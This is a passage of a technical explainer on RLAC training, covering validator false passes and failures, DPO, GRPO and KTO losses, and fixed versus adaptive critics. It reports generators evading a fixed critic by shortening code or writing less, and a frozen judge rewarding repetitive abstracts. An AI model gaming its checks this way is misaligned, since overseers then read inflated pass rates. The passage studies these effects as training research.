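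The error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. In another experiment, the check accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, and accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then allowed errors on only one side of the correct answer, which halved the range of wrong answers that could pass. The results got worse, apparently because the check now pushed the model to err consistently in that direction.

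Systematic false failures did less harm. A check that rejected every correct answer written in English gave models almost no reward at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. When false failures cover an entire subject, though, the model can't avoid them by changing how it answers, so it learns nothing about that subject.

Only the generator adapts to the check in these experiments. In RLAC the critic adapts too, so the milder results for false failures may not carry over. If the generator learns to avoid one kind of statement that the validator wrongly fails, the critic can look for another. The critic also makes false passes worse. If the validator misses a certain kind of error, the critic gets no reward for pointing it out and learns to propose other kinds, so the generator can keep making that error.

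Different types of check tend to make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that when a program compares a final answer with a known one, its errors are mostly false failures, often over formatting or notation. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. With unit tests, the errors are mostly false passes, because the tests leave cases out. RLAC's code validator can make both kinds of error, because it compares outputs exactly and tries only the inputs the critic proposes.

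A developer who can't fix every error in the check should start with those that recur across tasks. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems with a check that accepted some wrong answers. One repair made the check reject a wrong answer it had accepted on every problem. Another fixed the same number of errors, but each was a wrong answer accepted on only one problem. The model reached 98.7% accuracy with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

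Training reward stayed above 97% after either repair, so it would not have revealed the difference. The experiment is far simpler than writing biographies, but it suggests checking whether the validator accepts mistakes that the generator already makes on many tasks.

### Accepting a validator before training

Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers measure false passes and false failures on the trained model's own outputs, report the two separately, and probe a check with inputs designed to fool it. Together with the results above, these recommendations suggest the following tests before RLAC training begins.

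1. Have people label failure claims that the untrained critic makes about the generator's own outputs. Randomly chosen statements would make the validator look better than it is, because the critic will search for unusual cases.
2. Measure false passes and false failures separately, then convert the false-failure rate into the chance that a flawless output fails. For a text with 30 statements, keeping that chance near 5% requires a false-failure rate of about 0.2%.
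3. Label enough true statements to support the result. If the validator makes no mistakes on $n$ of them, its false-failure rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% takes about 60 true statements, but 0.2% takes about 1,500.
4. Try to cheat. For biographies, submit statements that the text never makes and paraphrases that change its meaning. For code, submit inputs that the task does not allow and correct programs that return a different valid answer.
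5. Run the critic's tests on reference solutions from two unrelated sources, and have a person examine every disagreement. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both solutions may contain the same mistake.
6. Repeat each check several times. Random errors change from one attempt to the next, and a majority vote reduces them. If a wrong verdict stays the same, look for what the affected outputs have in common.
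7. Repair the errors that recur across many tasks first, especially false passes for mistakes the generator already makes, then measure again on new examples.
8. Set aside labelled examples and a budget for repeating these measurements during training, because the validator will face different outputs and claims as both models change.

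## Sampling outputs, forming pairs and updating the generator

RLAC turns the validator's verdicts into preference pairs and then updates the generator with DPO. Wu and colleagues use $K=10$ outputs per task and $N=4$ failure claims per output for biographies, and $K=8$ and $N=2$ for code.

### Turning several verdicts into one label

For one person in the biography task, the generator's half of a round has five steps:

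1. The generator writes ten biographies.
2. The critic makes four failure claims about each biography.
3. The validator returns 1 or 0 for each claim.
4. A biography passes if it survives all four claims and fails otherwise.
5. A passing biography and a failing one form a preference pair.

The DPO update then uses the pairs from all 120 people.

Wu and colleagues' printed algorithm is simpler than this. It draws one claim per output and uses the verdict on that claim as the label, then separately draws $N$ claims to train the critic. However, they explain in the appendix that $K$ must be large enough for one candidate to pass every critic check while another fails at least one. This implies that the label is the smallest of all $N$ verdicts, which is the objective's rule applied to four checks instead of all possible ones.

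The number of checks is also evidence that the experiments used the same claims for both purposes. Each round of biographies takes 4,800 checks, and the run with the larger generator and eight-sentence biographies used 76,800, exactly 16 rounds. A fifth claim for the generator's label would bring each round to 6,000 checks, which does not divide evenly into 76,800. Exhaustive checking would take about 36,000 checks per round, so 76,800 would cover only two rounds. For code, each round takes 32,000 checks, with 2,000 problems, eight functions per problem and two tests per function.

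If the validator only had to label outputs for the generator, it could stop at the first confirmed failure, which is enough to determine the label. If each claim has a 40% chance of being confirmed, a biography would need 2.2 checks on average instead of four. But the critic learns from comparisons between confirmed and unconfirmed claims about the same output, and stopping early would lose some of those comparisons.

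A developer could also rank the ten biographies by how many of their four claims they survive. Ties across a whole group would then be very rare, and the developer could prefer a biography that survived three claims to one that survived none. But this would change the generator's goal to having fewer errors on average, as under exhaustive checking, and some of the preferred texts would contain an error the validator had already confirmed.

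### How often a group yields a pair

A group (all the outputs for one task) is useful only if it contains both a pass and a failure. If each output passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of this is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

where $p^K$ is the chance that all $K$ outputs pass and $(1-p)^K$ the chance that all fail. A group with $k$ passes contains $k(K-k)$ possible pairs, so the average number is $K(K-1)p(1-p)$. The table gives both values for $K=10$, assuming that claims about the same output are independent.

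| Chance of surviving one claim | Claims per output | Chance of passing ($p$) | Chance of a mixed group | Average number of possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 21.6 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 10.2 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 13.6 |

Extra claims therefore help when the critic's hit rate is low and hurt when it is high. When the validator confirms 40% of claims, using four claims per biography instead of one leaves a quarter of the groups with no passing biography. When it confirms 5%, one claim per biography leaves most groups with no failures, and using four makes more than twice as many groups useful. A developer could raise the number of claims, $N$, as the hit rate falls during training, although Wu and colleagues keep it fixed.

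Real claims are not fully independent. If the critic makes the same claim about a biography four times, the chance of passing stays at 0.60 instead of dropping to 0.13.

Wu and colleagues took their values of $K$ from earlier work on the same two tasks. They chose a larger $N$ for biographies because the possible errors are more varied and there are few people to write about. Biographies yield far fewer pairs per round than code. With $p=0.13$ and one pair per person, a round yields about 90 pairs, so 16 such rounds would yield about 1,400. For code, a 40% hit rate on each of two tests gives $p=0.36$ and a 97% chance of a mixed group, so 2,000 problems yield about 1,900 pairs in one round.

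These estimates are optimistic because they assume the same $p$ for every task. Suppose half the people are so well known that their biographies pass 99% of the time, and the other half are so obscure that theirs pass 1% of the time. Only about 10% of the groups would be mixed, whereas almost all would be if everyone's biographies passed at the average rate of 50%.

This effect can be large in mathematics training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used a model's measured success rates on 215,608 problems to calculate that, with eight answers per problem, 44% of groups would be all correct or all incorrect. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, similarly report that training skipped about half of their mathematics problems in each batch.

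Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but the probability rises slowly with group size. For 95% of groups to be mixed, each group needs 22 outputs when $p=0.13$ and 59 when $p=0.95$. It is often more efficient to draw a new group when the first is uniform, or to spend more outputs on the tasks that need them. Each new group of ten biographies requires 40 checks.

Groups can also become more uniform during training. Lanchantin and colleagues found that a model's probability became much less evenly spread over possible next words when they trained it on mathematics with fresh samples. Adding a term to the loss that rewards variety did not reliably solve the problem. If a generator comes to write nearly the same biography ten times, all ten will tend to pass or fail together.

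### Choosing pairs from a mixed group

Suppose one of ten biographies passes and nine fail, which is close to the average when $p=0.13$. These form nine possible pairs, all containing the same passing biography. RLAC's loss formula averages over pairs but does not specify how many to draw from each group.

In their mathematics experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues chose one correct and one incorrect answer at random. They also tried every possible pair, giving each group the same total weight, and saw no substantial change in performance. One random pair is therefore a reasonable default, although it leaves eight of the ten biographies out of the update.

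Using all nine pairs would not make the passing biography any more trustworthy, because the validator has checked at most four of its roughly 30 statements.

### The DPO loss

RLAC's generator minimises the standard DPO loss, averaged over tasks and pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^g(a^+\mid s)}{\pi^g_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^g(a^-\mid s)}{\pi^g_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right)$$

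Here $s$ is the task, $a^+$ the passing output and $a^-$ the failing one. The current generator is $\pi^g$ and the reference model is $\pi^g_{\text{ref}}$. Each logarithm, called a **log-ratio**, compares how likely a text is under the current generator with how likely it is under the reference model. A value of 0 means the text is equally likely under both, +2 means it is about 7.4 times as likely under the current generator, and −1 means it is about 0.37 times as likely.

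The expression in the large brackets is the **margin**, and $\beta$ sets its scale. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the margin grows, so training widens the gap between the two log-ratios.

The formula comes from a different-looking problem, in which a model tries to earn a high reward $r$ while paying a penalty of $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible model multiplies each text's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

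$$r(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \text{a term that depends only on } s$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, people prefer $a^+$ to $a^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-))$. The extra term cancels in the difference because both texts answer the same task. The resulting expression is the probability inside the DPO loss, and training maximises its logarithm.

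Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and some training has brought the passing biography's log-ratio to +2 and the failing one's to −1. The margin is $0.1 \times (2-(-1)) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, the loss is $-\ln 0.574 \approx 0.55$.

The gradient determines what happens next. With $m$ for the margin, it is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi^g(a^+\mid s) - \nabla\log\pi^g(a^-\mid s)\big]$$

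Training moves against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the passing text and lowers that of the failing text. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ scales the gradient. In the example it is $0.1 \times 0.426 \approx 0.043$, compared with 0.05 when both log-ratios are 0.

If training could adjust the two log-probabilities directly, a step of size 10 would change each by about 0.43. The log-ratios would become +2.43 and −1.43, and the loss would fall to 0.52. A real update changes weights that affect every text the generator might write, so the two log-probabilities may move by different amounts, or even in the same direction.

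| Log-ratio of passing text | Log-ratio of failing text | Margin | Loss | Strength of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.043 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.043 |
| −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.057 |
| +20 | −10 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The push is strongest when the rejected output has the higher log-ratio, and it fades as the chosen output's log-ratio rises above the rejected one's. With $\beta=0.1$, the gap must reach 30 before the push drops to about a tenth of its starting strength. With $\beta=0.01$, the gap must reach 300, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the generator move further from the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues used 0.1 for mathematics and 0.01 for following general instructions.

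The loss can fall without more outputs passing. Lanchantin and colleagues note that no theoretical guarantee links DPO's loss to the expected reward. In RLAC, the loss is computed only on the sampled pairs, while the pass rate also depends on what the generator writes next and how well the critic finds failures in it.

### Resetting the reference model

RLAC replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator after every round. The printed algorithm omits the step that copies the updated weights back into the generator, but presumably the updated generator replaces the old one and also becomes the next reference model.

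After a reset, every log-ratio returns to 0 and the loss returns to 0.69. The loss therefore jumps back up at each new round even when the generator is improving, so it is a poor measure of progress across rounds.

Resetting the reference model each round also lets small changes accumulate over the whole run, because the reference model only discourages large changes within a round. If a text's log-ratio rises by 0.5 in each of 16 rounds, the text ends up about 3,000 times as likely as at the start. If a failing text's log-ratio falls by the same amount each round, the two log-ratios measured against a fixed reference model would be 16 apart by the end, and the push to separate the texts would be about a third of its original strength. Resetting restores the push to full strength at the start of each round.

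Lanchantin and colleagues found that updating the reference model along with the generator kept training stable in mathematics. When they kept the original reference model, answers sometimes became extremely short and performance fell. Short answers had been more likely to be correct at the start, so the model could learn brevity as a shortcut. For general instructions, training worked even with a fixed reference model, so the benefit of updating it depends on the task and settings.

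Biographies offer a similar shortcut, which Wu and colleagues' fixed number of sentences only partly closes.

Each reset comes with new samples, which strongly affect the results. Lanchantin and colleagues compared training on answers written entirely in advance with training that refreshed the sampling model every 100 steps, every ten steps or every step. The starting model solved 47.4% of a set of mathematics problems. Training on the answers written in advance raised this to 53.7%, while the three versions with refreshed sampling reached between 57.2% and 58.9%, so samples for mathematics do not have to be new at every step. For general instructions, refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable to use. RLAC similarly gathers a batch of outputs, trains on it and then samples again.

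### One error counts against the whole output

Suppose a biography contains 27 true statements and three false ones, and the validator confirms one of the errors. The DPO loss lowers the probability of the entire text, without using the sentence number or short error description that the critic supplied. In the canvas function, it lowers the probability of the correct fill and clear branches along with the faulty resize branch.

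Much of this unfair penalty cancels out. If the passing and failing biographies both correctly call Amina Wadud an Islamic scholar, the update raises the probability of that wording in one and lowers it in the other. The remaining effect is on the differences between the texts, which include harmless choices of wording as well as errors. The harmless differences should average out over many pairs, but a round has only about 90, which is few for this purpose.

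A more precise pair would be the failing biography and a copy with only the false statement changed. The critic's output already identifies the sentence to rewrite. RLAC does not form pairs this way, and doing so would worsen another problem with DPO because the two texts would be almost identical.

### Both probabilities can fall

The table of log-ratios above includes two cases with the same loss. In one, the passing text has become more likely and the failing text less likely. In the other, both have become less likely, but the failing text has fallen further. The losses are equal because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

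Researchers call a fall in the preferred text's probability **likelihood displacement**. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows that the most likely preferred and rejected answers can both lose a great deal of probability after DPO. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other texts gain what these two lose. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that these other texts may never have appeared in the training data. In RLAC, they would be outputs that the critic has not yet examined.

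*Rethinking DPO* traces part of the problem to the logarithm. Suppose a passing text and a failing text each have a probability of 0.010. Raising the passing text to 0.015 adds 0.41 to its log-ratio, but lowering the failing text to 0.005 subtracts 0.69 from its own. The same change in probability therefore affects the loss more when it lowers the failing text, so training can end up mostly teaching the model to avoid failing texts.

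Displacement is more likely when the two texts in a pair are similar. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that an update on one answer also changes the probability of answers with similar meanings, and that the effects of many pairs can interfere with one another. Lowering the probability of a failing biography of Wadud may therefore also lower the probability of the passing one, which shares many phrases with it. The risk is greater for code, where a correct function and a faulty one may differ by a single line.

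*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that probability can shift from a preferred answer to one with the opposite meaning. When the researchers trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, this displacement could make it less safe. They prevented this by scoring how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were and removing the pairs with high scores. RLAC could apply the same filter, but it would discard pairs in which the two texts differ mainly by the confirmed error, and those give the clearest training signal.

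Some falls in an answer's probability are harmless. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that learning complex preferences can require a model to spread its probability over more answers, which makes the previously most likely ones less likely. An eight-sentence biography can be worded in a huge number of ways, so it doesn't matter if one exact wording becomes less likely, as long as the alternatives are equally accurate.

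Fresh samples may reduce the danger of displacement. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics training, the correct answers lost little probability, and adding a term that directly raised their probability did not help. RLAC also resamples every round, so if probability shifts to a new kind of bad output, the generator will begin to produce it and the critic can flag it. A developer can watch for displacement by recording the average log-ratio of passing texts within each round and comparing it with the pass rate on new samples.

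### What GRPO would change

Wu and colleagues chose DPO because it is simple and stable, but note that any reinforcement learning method could use the same verdicts. With GRPO, the generator would learn from all ten biographies in a group instead of one pair. Each biography's reward would be its label, 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from it and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

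With one pass and nine failures, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.3. The passing biography gets a score of $(1-0.1)/0.3 = 3$, and each failing one gets $(0-0.1)/0.3 \approx -0.33$. GRPO then raises or lowers the probability of each text in proportion to its score.

The result is closely related to DPO. Bay and Yearick show that, leaving aside GRPO's clipping and KL penalty, its update for a group with $k$ passes among $K$ outputs is

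$$\frac{\sqrt{k(K-k)}}{K}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big)$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction that would make the passing texts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the failing texts. At the start of an RLAC round, when all log-ratios are 0, averaging the DPO gradient over every possible pair gives the same direction as GRPO, but a different step size. GRPO gives a group a weight of 0.5 when half its texts pass, 0.3 when one in ten passes, and 0 when all pass or all fail. DPO gives every mixed group the same weight if each contributes one pair.

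*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reach similar conclusions about GRPO. In *It Takes Two* (2025), Wu, Ma and colleagues (a different team from RLAC's) tested the extent of the similarity by running GRPO with only two answers per problem. On mathematics, this kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the answers and about a fifth of the training time. Average accuracy fell by at most 4.85 percentage points on any benchmark.

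RLAC may not need ten outputs per task. At $p=0.13$, groups of two need about nine outputs for each mixed group, while groups of ten need about 13. If each group supplies only one pair, small groups therefore yield more pairs from the same number of outputs, provided there are plenty of tasks. RLAC's biography task has only 120 people, so with smaller groups the generator would have to return to the same people more often. The argument in *It Takes Two* also depends on updating the model between these visits, so that it has a better chance on difficult problems the next time.

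Lanchantin and colleagues got better results with somewhat larger groups. Their model solved 55.7% of mathematics problems after GRPO training with four answers per group, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with 12. Bay and Yearick add that small groups give less weight to difficult tasks. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, a group of eight produces on average about half the update that a very large group would.

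### Comparing DPO and GRPO in practice

Comparisons between the two methods often don't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the samples' age, so the table lists training on fresh samples separately from training on pairs collected beforehand.

| Study | Task | Model size | DPO data | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Competition mathematics, % correct | 8 billion | Fresh | 58.7 | 58.1 |
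| Lanchantin and colleagues | General instructions (AlpacaEval), % wins | 8 billion | Fresh | 60.1 | 55.0 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Difficult instructions (ArenaHard), score | 8 billion | Fresh | 50.4 | 54.3 |
| Li | School mathematics, % correct | 1.5 billion | Collected beforehand | 49.1 | 58.0 |

The last row comes from *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), which compared methods using the same model family and software. GRPO led by 8.9 percentage points, but it was the only one of the two methods that used fresh samples. When Lanchantin and colleagues gave both methods fresh samples, neither was consistently better. The difference in mathematics was smaller than the uncertainty, and each method did better on one of the two instruction tests. RLAC resamples every round, so the comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues is more relevant to it than Li's.

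DPO has an advantage when the model almost never writes a good output, because the preferred text in a pair can come from somewhere else. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), models with 1.5 to seven billion parameters learned to base answers on a supplied text even when it contradicted what they had learned before. The models' own samples rarely contained the desired answers, and DPO produced large gains while GRPO produced small ones. RLAC could likewise use the reference solution as the passing half of a pair when all eight functions for a problem fail. However, Wu and colleagues hide the reference solutions from both models, and a generator trained on them would also learn any mistakes they contain.

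*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success rates of 21% with DPO and 18% with GRPO for a model trained to write plans that another system carries out. The researchers suggest that DPO suits the problem because the problem amounts to choosing the better of two plans.

DPO is also practical for RLAC because it does not depend on which model wrote the samples. Each round collects thousands of verdicts and then makes several updates from them, so the later updates use samples from a slightly outdated generator. GRPO is designed for samples from the current model and needs corrections when they are older, and Lanchantin and colleagues consider the theory behind those corrections unclear. However, they often saw DPO training suddenly diverge and had to change the optimiser's settings to make it stable.

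### PPO and unpaired labels

GRPO developed from an older reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimisation (**PPO**). PPO trains an additional network to predict the generator's reward on a task, then subtracts that prediction from each output's actual reward. (Reinforcement learning researchers also call this network a critic, but it makes no claims about failures.) If the network predicts 0.6 for biographies of Wadud, a failing biography scores −0.6 and a passing one scores +0.4. PPO therefore needs only one output per task and can still learn when every output in a batch fails.

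PPO's extra network for predicting the expected reward takes memory, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists removing it as a main benefit of GRPO. With DPO, RLAC already uses a generator, a critic and a reference model for each. PPO would add a prediction network for every model it trained. The predictions would also have to change as the critic improved, since a biography that usually passed in one round may usually fail in the next. *It Takes Two* notes that GRPO has often outperformed PPO on reasoning tasks despite its cruder estimate of the expected reward.

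Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (**KTO**) keeps DPO's log-ratios but doesn't need pairs, because it treats each output separately as good or bad. Training pushes the log-ratios of good outputs above a common baseline and those of bad outputs below it. All 1,200 biographies in a round could contribute, including those in groups where all ten failed.

KTO does not need pairs, so it can use groups in which every output passes or every output fails. That is appealing when a quarter of the groups are like this, but a group of failures gives KTO only texts to avoid. Lowering the probability of ten faulty biographies of an obscure person does not show the generator what to write instead. It may switch to other false statements, or to vague ones that the critic cannot challenge.

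Li's comparison does not show a clear advantage for KTO. At 1.5 billion parameters, KTO scored 51.2% on school mathematics and DPO scored 49.1%. At seven billion, DPO led by 83.9% to 80.2%. Those experiments used data collected as pairs, so they did not test KTO's ability to learn from groups that produce no pairs. Li also tested 20 DPO variants, including KTO, with five runs each at the smaller size, and none was significantly better than the original DPO. Changing the loss typically changed scores by about one percentage point, while using fresh samples changed them by about nine. A developer using RLAC would probably gain more from finding additional people to write about, or from redrawing uniform groups, than from replacing DPO.

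## Training the critic alongside the generator

The generator learns only about failures that the critic proposes. In the biography experiments, both models start as copies of the same language model, so the critic initially has no more information about Amina Wadud than the generator does.

### What the critic writes

The critic answers the biography prompt with a reason, a sentence number and a short false statement. Wu and colleagues tell it to rely on its existing knowledge and give it a four-sentence example about Albert Einstein. The sample answer picks the second sentence, which says he was born in New York City, and gives Ulm, Germany, as the correct birthplace. The first sentence is also wrong, because it says Einstein discovered the photoelectric effect, which he explained but did not discover. The example therefore steers the critic towards the more obvious mistake.

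For code, the critic first thinks through possible bugs, then writes its test.

In both formats, the critic writes its reasoning first so that it can use it when writing the claim. The validator checks only the claim, so if the critic picks a false statement for a mistaken reason, the failure still counts as confirmed, and training makes the mistaken reason more likely too.

Neither prompt lets the critic answer that it found nothing wrong, so if a biography is flawless, all four of the critic's claims about it will be false.

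### Pairs and loss

As with the two canvas tests, a confirmed claim is preferred to another claim about the same output that was invalid or that the output survived. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^c(c^+\mid s,a)}{\pi^c_{\text{ref}}(c^+\mid s,a)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^c(c^-\mid s,a)}{\pi^c_{\text{ref}}(c^-\mid s,a)}\right)$$

where $c^+$ is the confirmed claim and $c^-$ the rejected one. This is the generator's DPO loss with claims in place of outputs. The output $a$ now stands next to the task $s$ as part of what the model reads. Both claims concern the same output, so the loss teaches the critic where a text is wrong, not which texts are bad.

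The critic gets far more pairs than the generator. If the critic's hit rate is 40% and its claims are independent, 84% of biographies have at least one confirmed and one rejected claim. That gives about 1,000 critic pairs per round, compared with about 90 for the generator. For code, the same hit rate gives about 7,700 critic pairs and 1,900 generator pairs.

The supply of pairs shrinks as the generator improves, because a flawless output has no confirmed claims and so yields none. At a hit rate of 5%, only about 220 biographies per round would yield a pair.

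In a rejected claim, the critic has either misquoted the biography or quoted it correctly but objected to a true statement. The loss does not distinguish between these mistakes, so an early rise in the hit rate may only mean that the critic has learned to quote accurately. Developers can detect this by separately recording the share of claims that misquote the biography.

### The Wadud biography before and after training

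Wu and colleagues show one biography of Wadud to the critic before and after training. The untrained critic objected to the first sentence, which calls her a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. Its reason only negated the sentence and offered no fact against it.

The trained critic instead made the specific objection described earlier, that the Friday prayer she led took place in a church hall, not a mosque. The canvas example shows a similar shift, from tests that would suit almost any program to one aimed at the bug.

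Even the trained critic may not have picked the most obvious error. The biography also calls Wadud a professor at the University of Durham, although she spent most of her academic career at Virginia Commonwealth University. The critic's choice does not affect the generator's label, because one confirmed failure is enough to reject the biography.

### Biographies with a fixed critic

To test whether the critic has to keep learning, Wu and colleagues compared the full method's **adaptive critic** with a **fixed critic**, which stays the same while the generator trains. They used the smaller of their two biography generators.

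| | Before training | Fixed critic | Adaptive critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements per biography | 19.62 | 17.77 | 21.58 |
| False statements per biography | 12.08 | 3.77 | 4.84 |
| FactScore | 0.619 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
| Share of claims that pass late in training | – | about 0.81 | about 0.6 |

The fixed critic's lead in FactScore is too small to matter, at half the standard deviation across three runs of the full method, which averaged 0.831. The difference of 3.8 true statements per biography is much harder to attribute to chance, since the standard deviation was 0.3 for the full method and 1.0 for the most variable method that Wu and colleagues repeated. However, they ran the fixed critic only once.

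Wu and colleagues conclude that the fixed critic raises precision by making the generator write less. The resulting biographies contain 1.1 fewer false statements than the adaptive critic's, but also 3.8 fewer true ones. A reader would prefer the shorter biographies only if one false statement did more harm than about three and a half true ones did good.

The pass rates suggest that the generator learned to avoid what the fixed critic looks for. A pass rate of 0.81 means the fixed critic has a hit rate of 19%, only slightly better than picking statements at random, since about 17.5% of the statements in the resulting biographies are false. The adaptive critic has a hit rate of about 40% when 18% of statements are false, more than twice the rate of random picking. These comparisons are rough because the hit rates come from training and the error rates come from biographies of 50 other people.

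Even random checks favour texts with a smaller share of errors, so FactScore can still improve. At this pass rate, almost every group of ten should contain both a pass and a failure. But the generator no longer has pressure to correct particular mistakes, and it can raise its pass rate by leaving out doubtful statements.

The length of these runs is unclear. Wu and colleagues give the adaptive critic's pass rate at round 16, but their plot ends at round 12, and the 48,000 checks they report for this run amount to ten rounds. The pass rates and FactScores in the table may therefore come from different points in training.

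### Code with a fixed critic

In the code experiments, the fixed critic's hit rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the adaptive critic's stayed above 39%. Each round has 32,000 tests, so the fixed critic's drop is much too large to be sampling noise.

Wu and colleagues report that the hit rate fell because the fixed critic's tests became small variations on earlier ones and the generator avoided detection by simplifying or shortening its functions instead of correcting them. The critic did not change, so the shift in its tests must have come from the functions it was reading. A falling hit rate can also be a good sign, because the critic finds fewer failures when the generator corrects its bugs.

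The final scores are weaker evidence. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and each score corresponds to a whole number of solved problems:

| Training | HumanEval (%) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 150 |
| Fixed critic | 92.1 | 151 |
| Adaptive critic | 93.3 | 153 |
| Adaptive critic, reference solutions from GPT-4o | 92.1 | 151 |

The adaptive critic's advantage on HumanEval is two problems. Taking the reference solutions from GPT-4o instead of Qwen reduced the improvement by the same amount, even though the critic was still adaptive. The HumanEval results alone therefore cannot show that an adaptive critic makes a model better at programming.

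To find out, one could run the trained critic on functions from both generators. If it exposed many more failures in functions from the generator trained against the fixed critic, that generator had learned to evade its critic. If the rates were similar, the fixed critic's lower hit rate would be mostly due to fewer bugs.

### Untrained or unchanging?

The fixed critic in these experiments is the original language model. Unlike the adaptive critic, it has not been trained to find errors and cannot respond to changes in the generator. Testing a critic that was trained for several rounds and then frozen would show how much each difference matters. If the frozen critic did as well as the adaptive one, developers could train one good critic and reuse it.

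Some evidence suggests that even a capable judge fails if it stays frozen. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) develops reinforced adversarial learning, in which the generator's only reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer came from a set of reference answers. The judge scores whole answers and does not name failures, so an external check has no claim to confirm.

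Bou and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter generator to write research abstracts. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the generator wasn't told the field. They first used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a frozen judge, which was told the field and asked to pick the real abstract from a pair. The generator's reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. When they instead trained a 14-billion-parameter judge alongside the generator, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed varied.

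The judges differed in more than whether they were frozen. The trained judge had learned from the reference abstracts and scored one abstract at a time, while the frozen judge, Haiku, compared two. The result still shows that a capable frozen judge can reward a generator for repeating one successful theme.

### The weak first rounds

RLAC trains the generator and critic from the same batch of outputs each round and does not train the critic beforehand. In the run with the larger biography generator, FactScore fell from 0.653 to 0.641 before rising to 0.889. Wu and colleagues explain that the early critic often proposes minor or nonexistent mistakes, so the generator gets little useful guidance.

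The dip may also be chance. For the smaller generator, the fall was 0.012, and the standard deviation across three runs was 0.006 before training and 0.016 after it. A weak critic is still a plausible cause, since the canvas example showed how one can push the generator towards a mistake.

A developer could train the critic alone for a few rounds on outputs from the untrained generator. Each round would require the usual 4,800 checks. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) gives its critic this kind of head start. It trains a generator to write the reasoning that leads to a given answer, in the style of a particular family of language models. The critic estimates whether a piece of reasoning is genuine. Like the judge in reinforced adversarial learning, it only scores the text and does not identify specific errors.

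Wang first trains the critic on 10,000 pairs of genuine and generated reasoning. This training stops once the critic gives the genuine text a probability at least 0.2 higher than the generated text, although it could learn to separate them further. The critic and generator are then trained together for five rounds, each with 5,000 new pieces of reasoning. Those that fool the critic are used to train it, and the rest are used in preference pairs for the generator.

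Developers using RLAC have a separate reason to end the critic's head start early. Raising the critic's hit rate from 40% to 60% would cut the share of groups with both passing and failing biographies from about 75% to 23%, unless the developer also used fewer claims per output.

Bou and colleagues automate this kind of pause. Their system skips updates to the judge while the judge's recent accuracy is above a threshold, 75% in most experiments, but never skips more than 50 in a row. The same rule could work in RLAC with the hit rate in place of accuracy.

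Another option is to train the models in longer turns. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* describes VisPlay, in which one model writes questions and another answers them. Each trains for 20 steps while the other stays frozen, and the cycle runs three times. In the paper's reproduction of VisPlay on six tasks, the final version of the answering model had the best validation score on only one. The differences were small, but keeping the models from every round and choosing among them on separate data takes little extra work.

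### How large the critic should be

Wang first tried a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps, the critic learned shortcuts that distinguished genuine from generated reasoning even on new pairs, but the generator could learn nothing useful from them. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator. TraceForge reports no scores for the failed attempt and compares no other stopping margins, so the choices of critic size and stopping margin both rest on experience with one system.

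Bou and colleagues tested the effect of judge size more systematically by changing the judge while keeping the generator the same. The table gives scores on held-out problems. In the last column, the reward came from an exact check of the answer instead of a judge.

| Task | Generator size | Judge of the same size (%) | Larger judge (%) | Exact check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
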